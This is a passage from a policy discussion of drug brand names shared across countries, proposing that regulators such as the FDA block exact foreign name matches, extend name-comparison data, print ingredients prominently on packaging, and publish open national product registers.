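Medicines regulators could prevent some shared names. For example, the FDA could make its advice against reusing foreign names binding. Merchant and colleagues found 27 exact matches, or about two a year, so rejecting exact matches would affect few companies. Extending the ban to similar names would be much harder, because the Iranian study found a foreign look-alike for almost every brand it examined.

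The FDA could also add foreign brands to the data behind POCA, its name-comparison software. Companies could then find conflicts with those brands before they spend money on a name, although a firm abroad might still adopt the same name later.

Renaming an existing product can leave one drug with two brand names, as happened with Brintellix. For older names, regulators could instead require the active ingredient to appear as prominently as the brand on every side of the box. This would help patients, pharmacists and anyone who photographs the label.

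The most useful change for chatbots would be free national registers in a common format, listing each product's brand, ingredient, strength, country and dates of sale. The registers should also keep the names of discontinued products. Regulators could use them to publish a joint list of shared names and update it every year, unlike the FDA's 2006 comparison.
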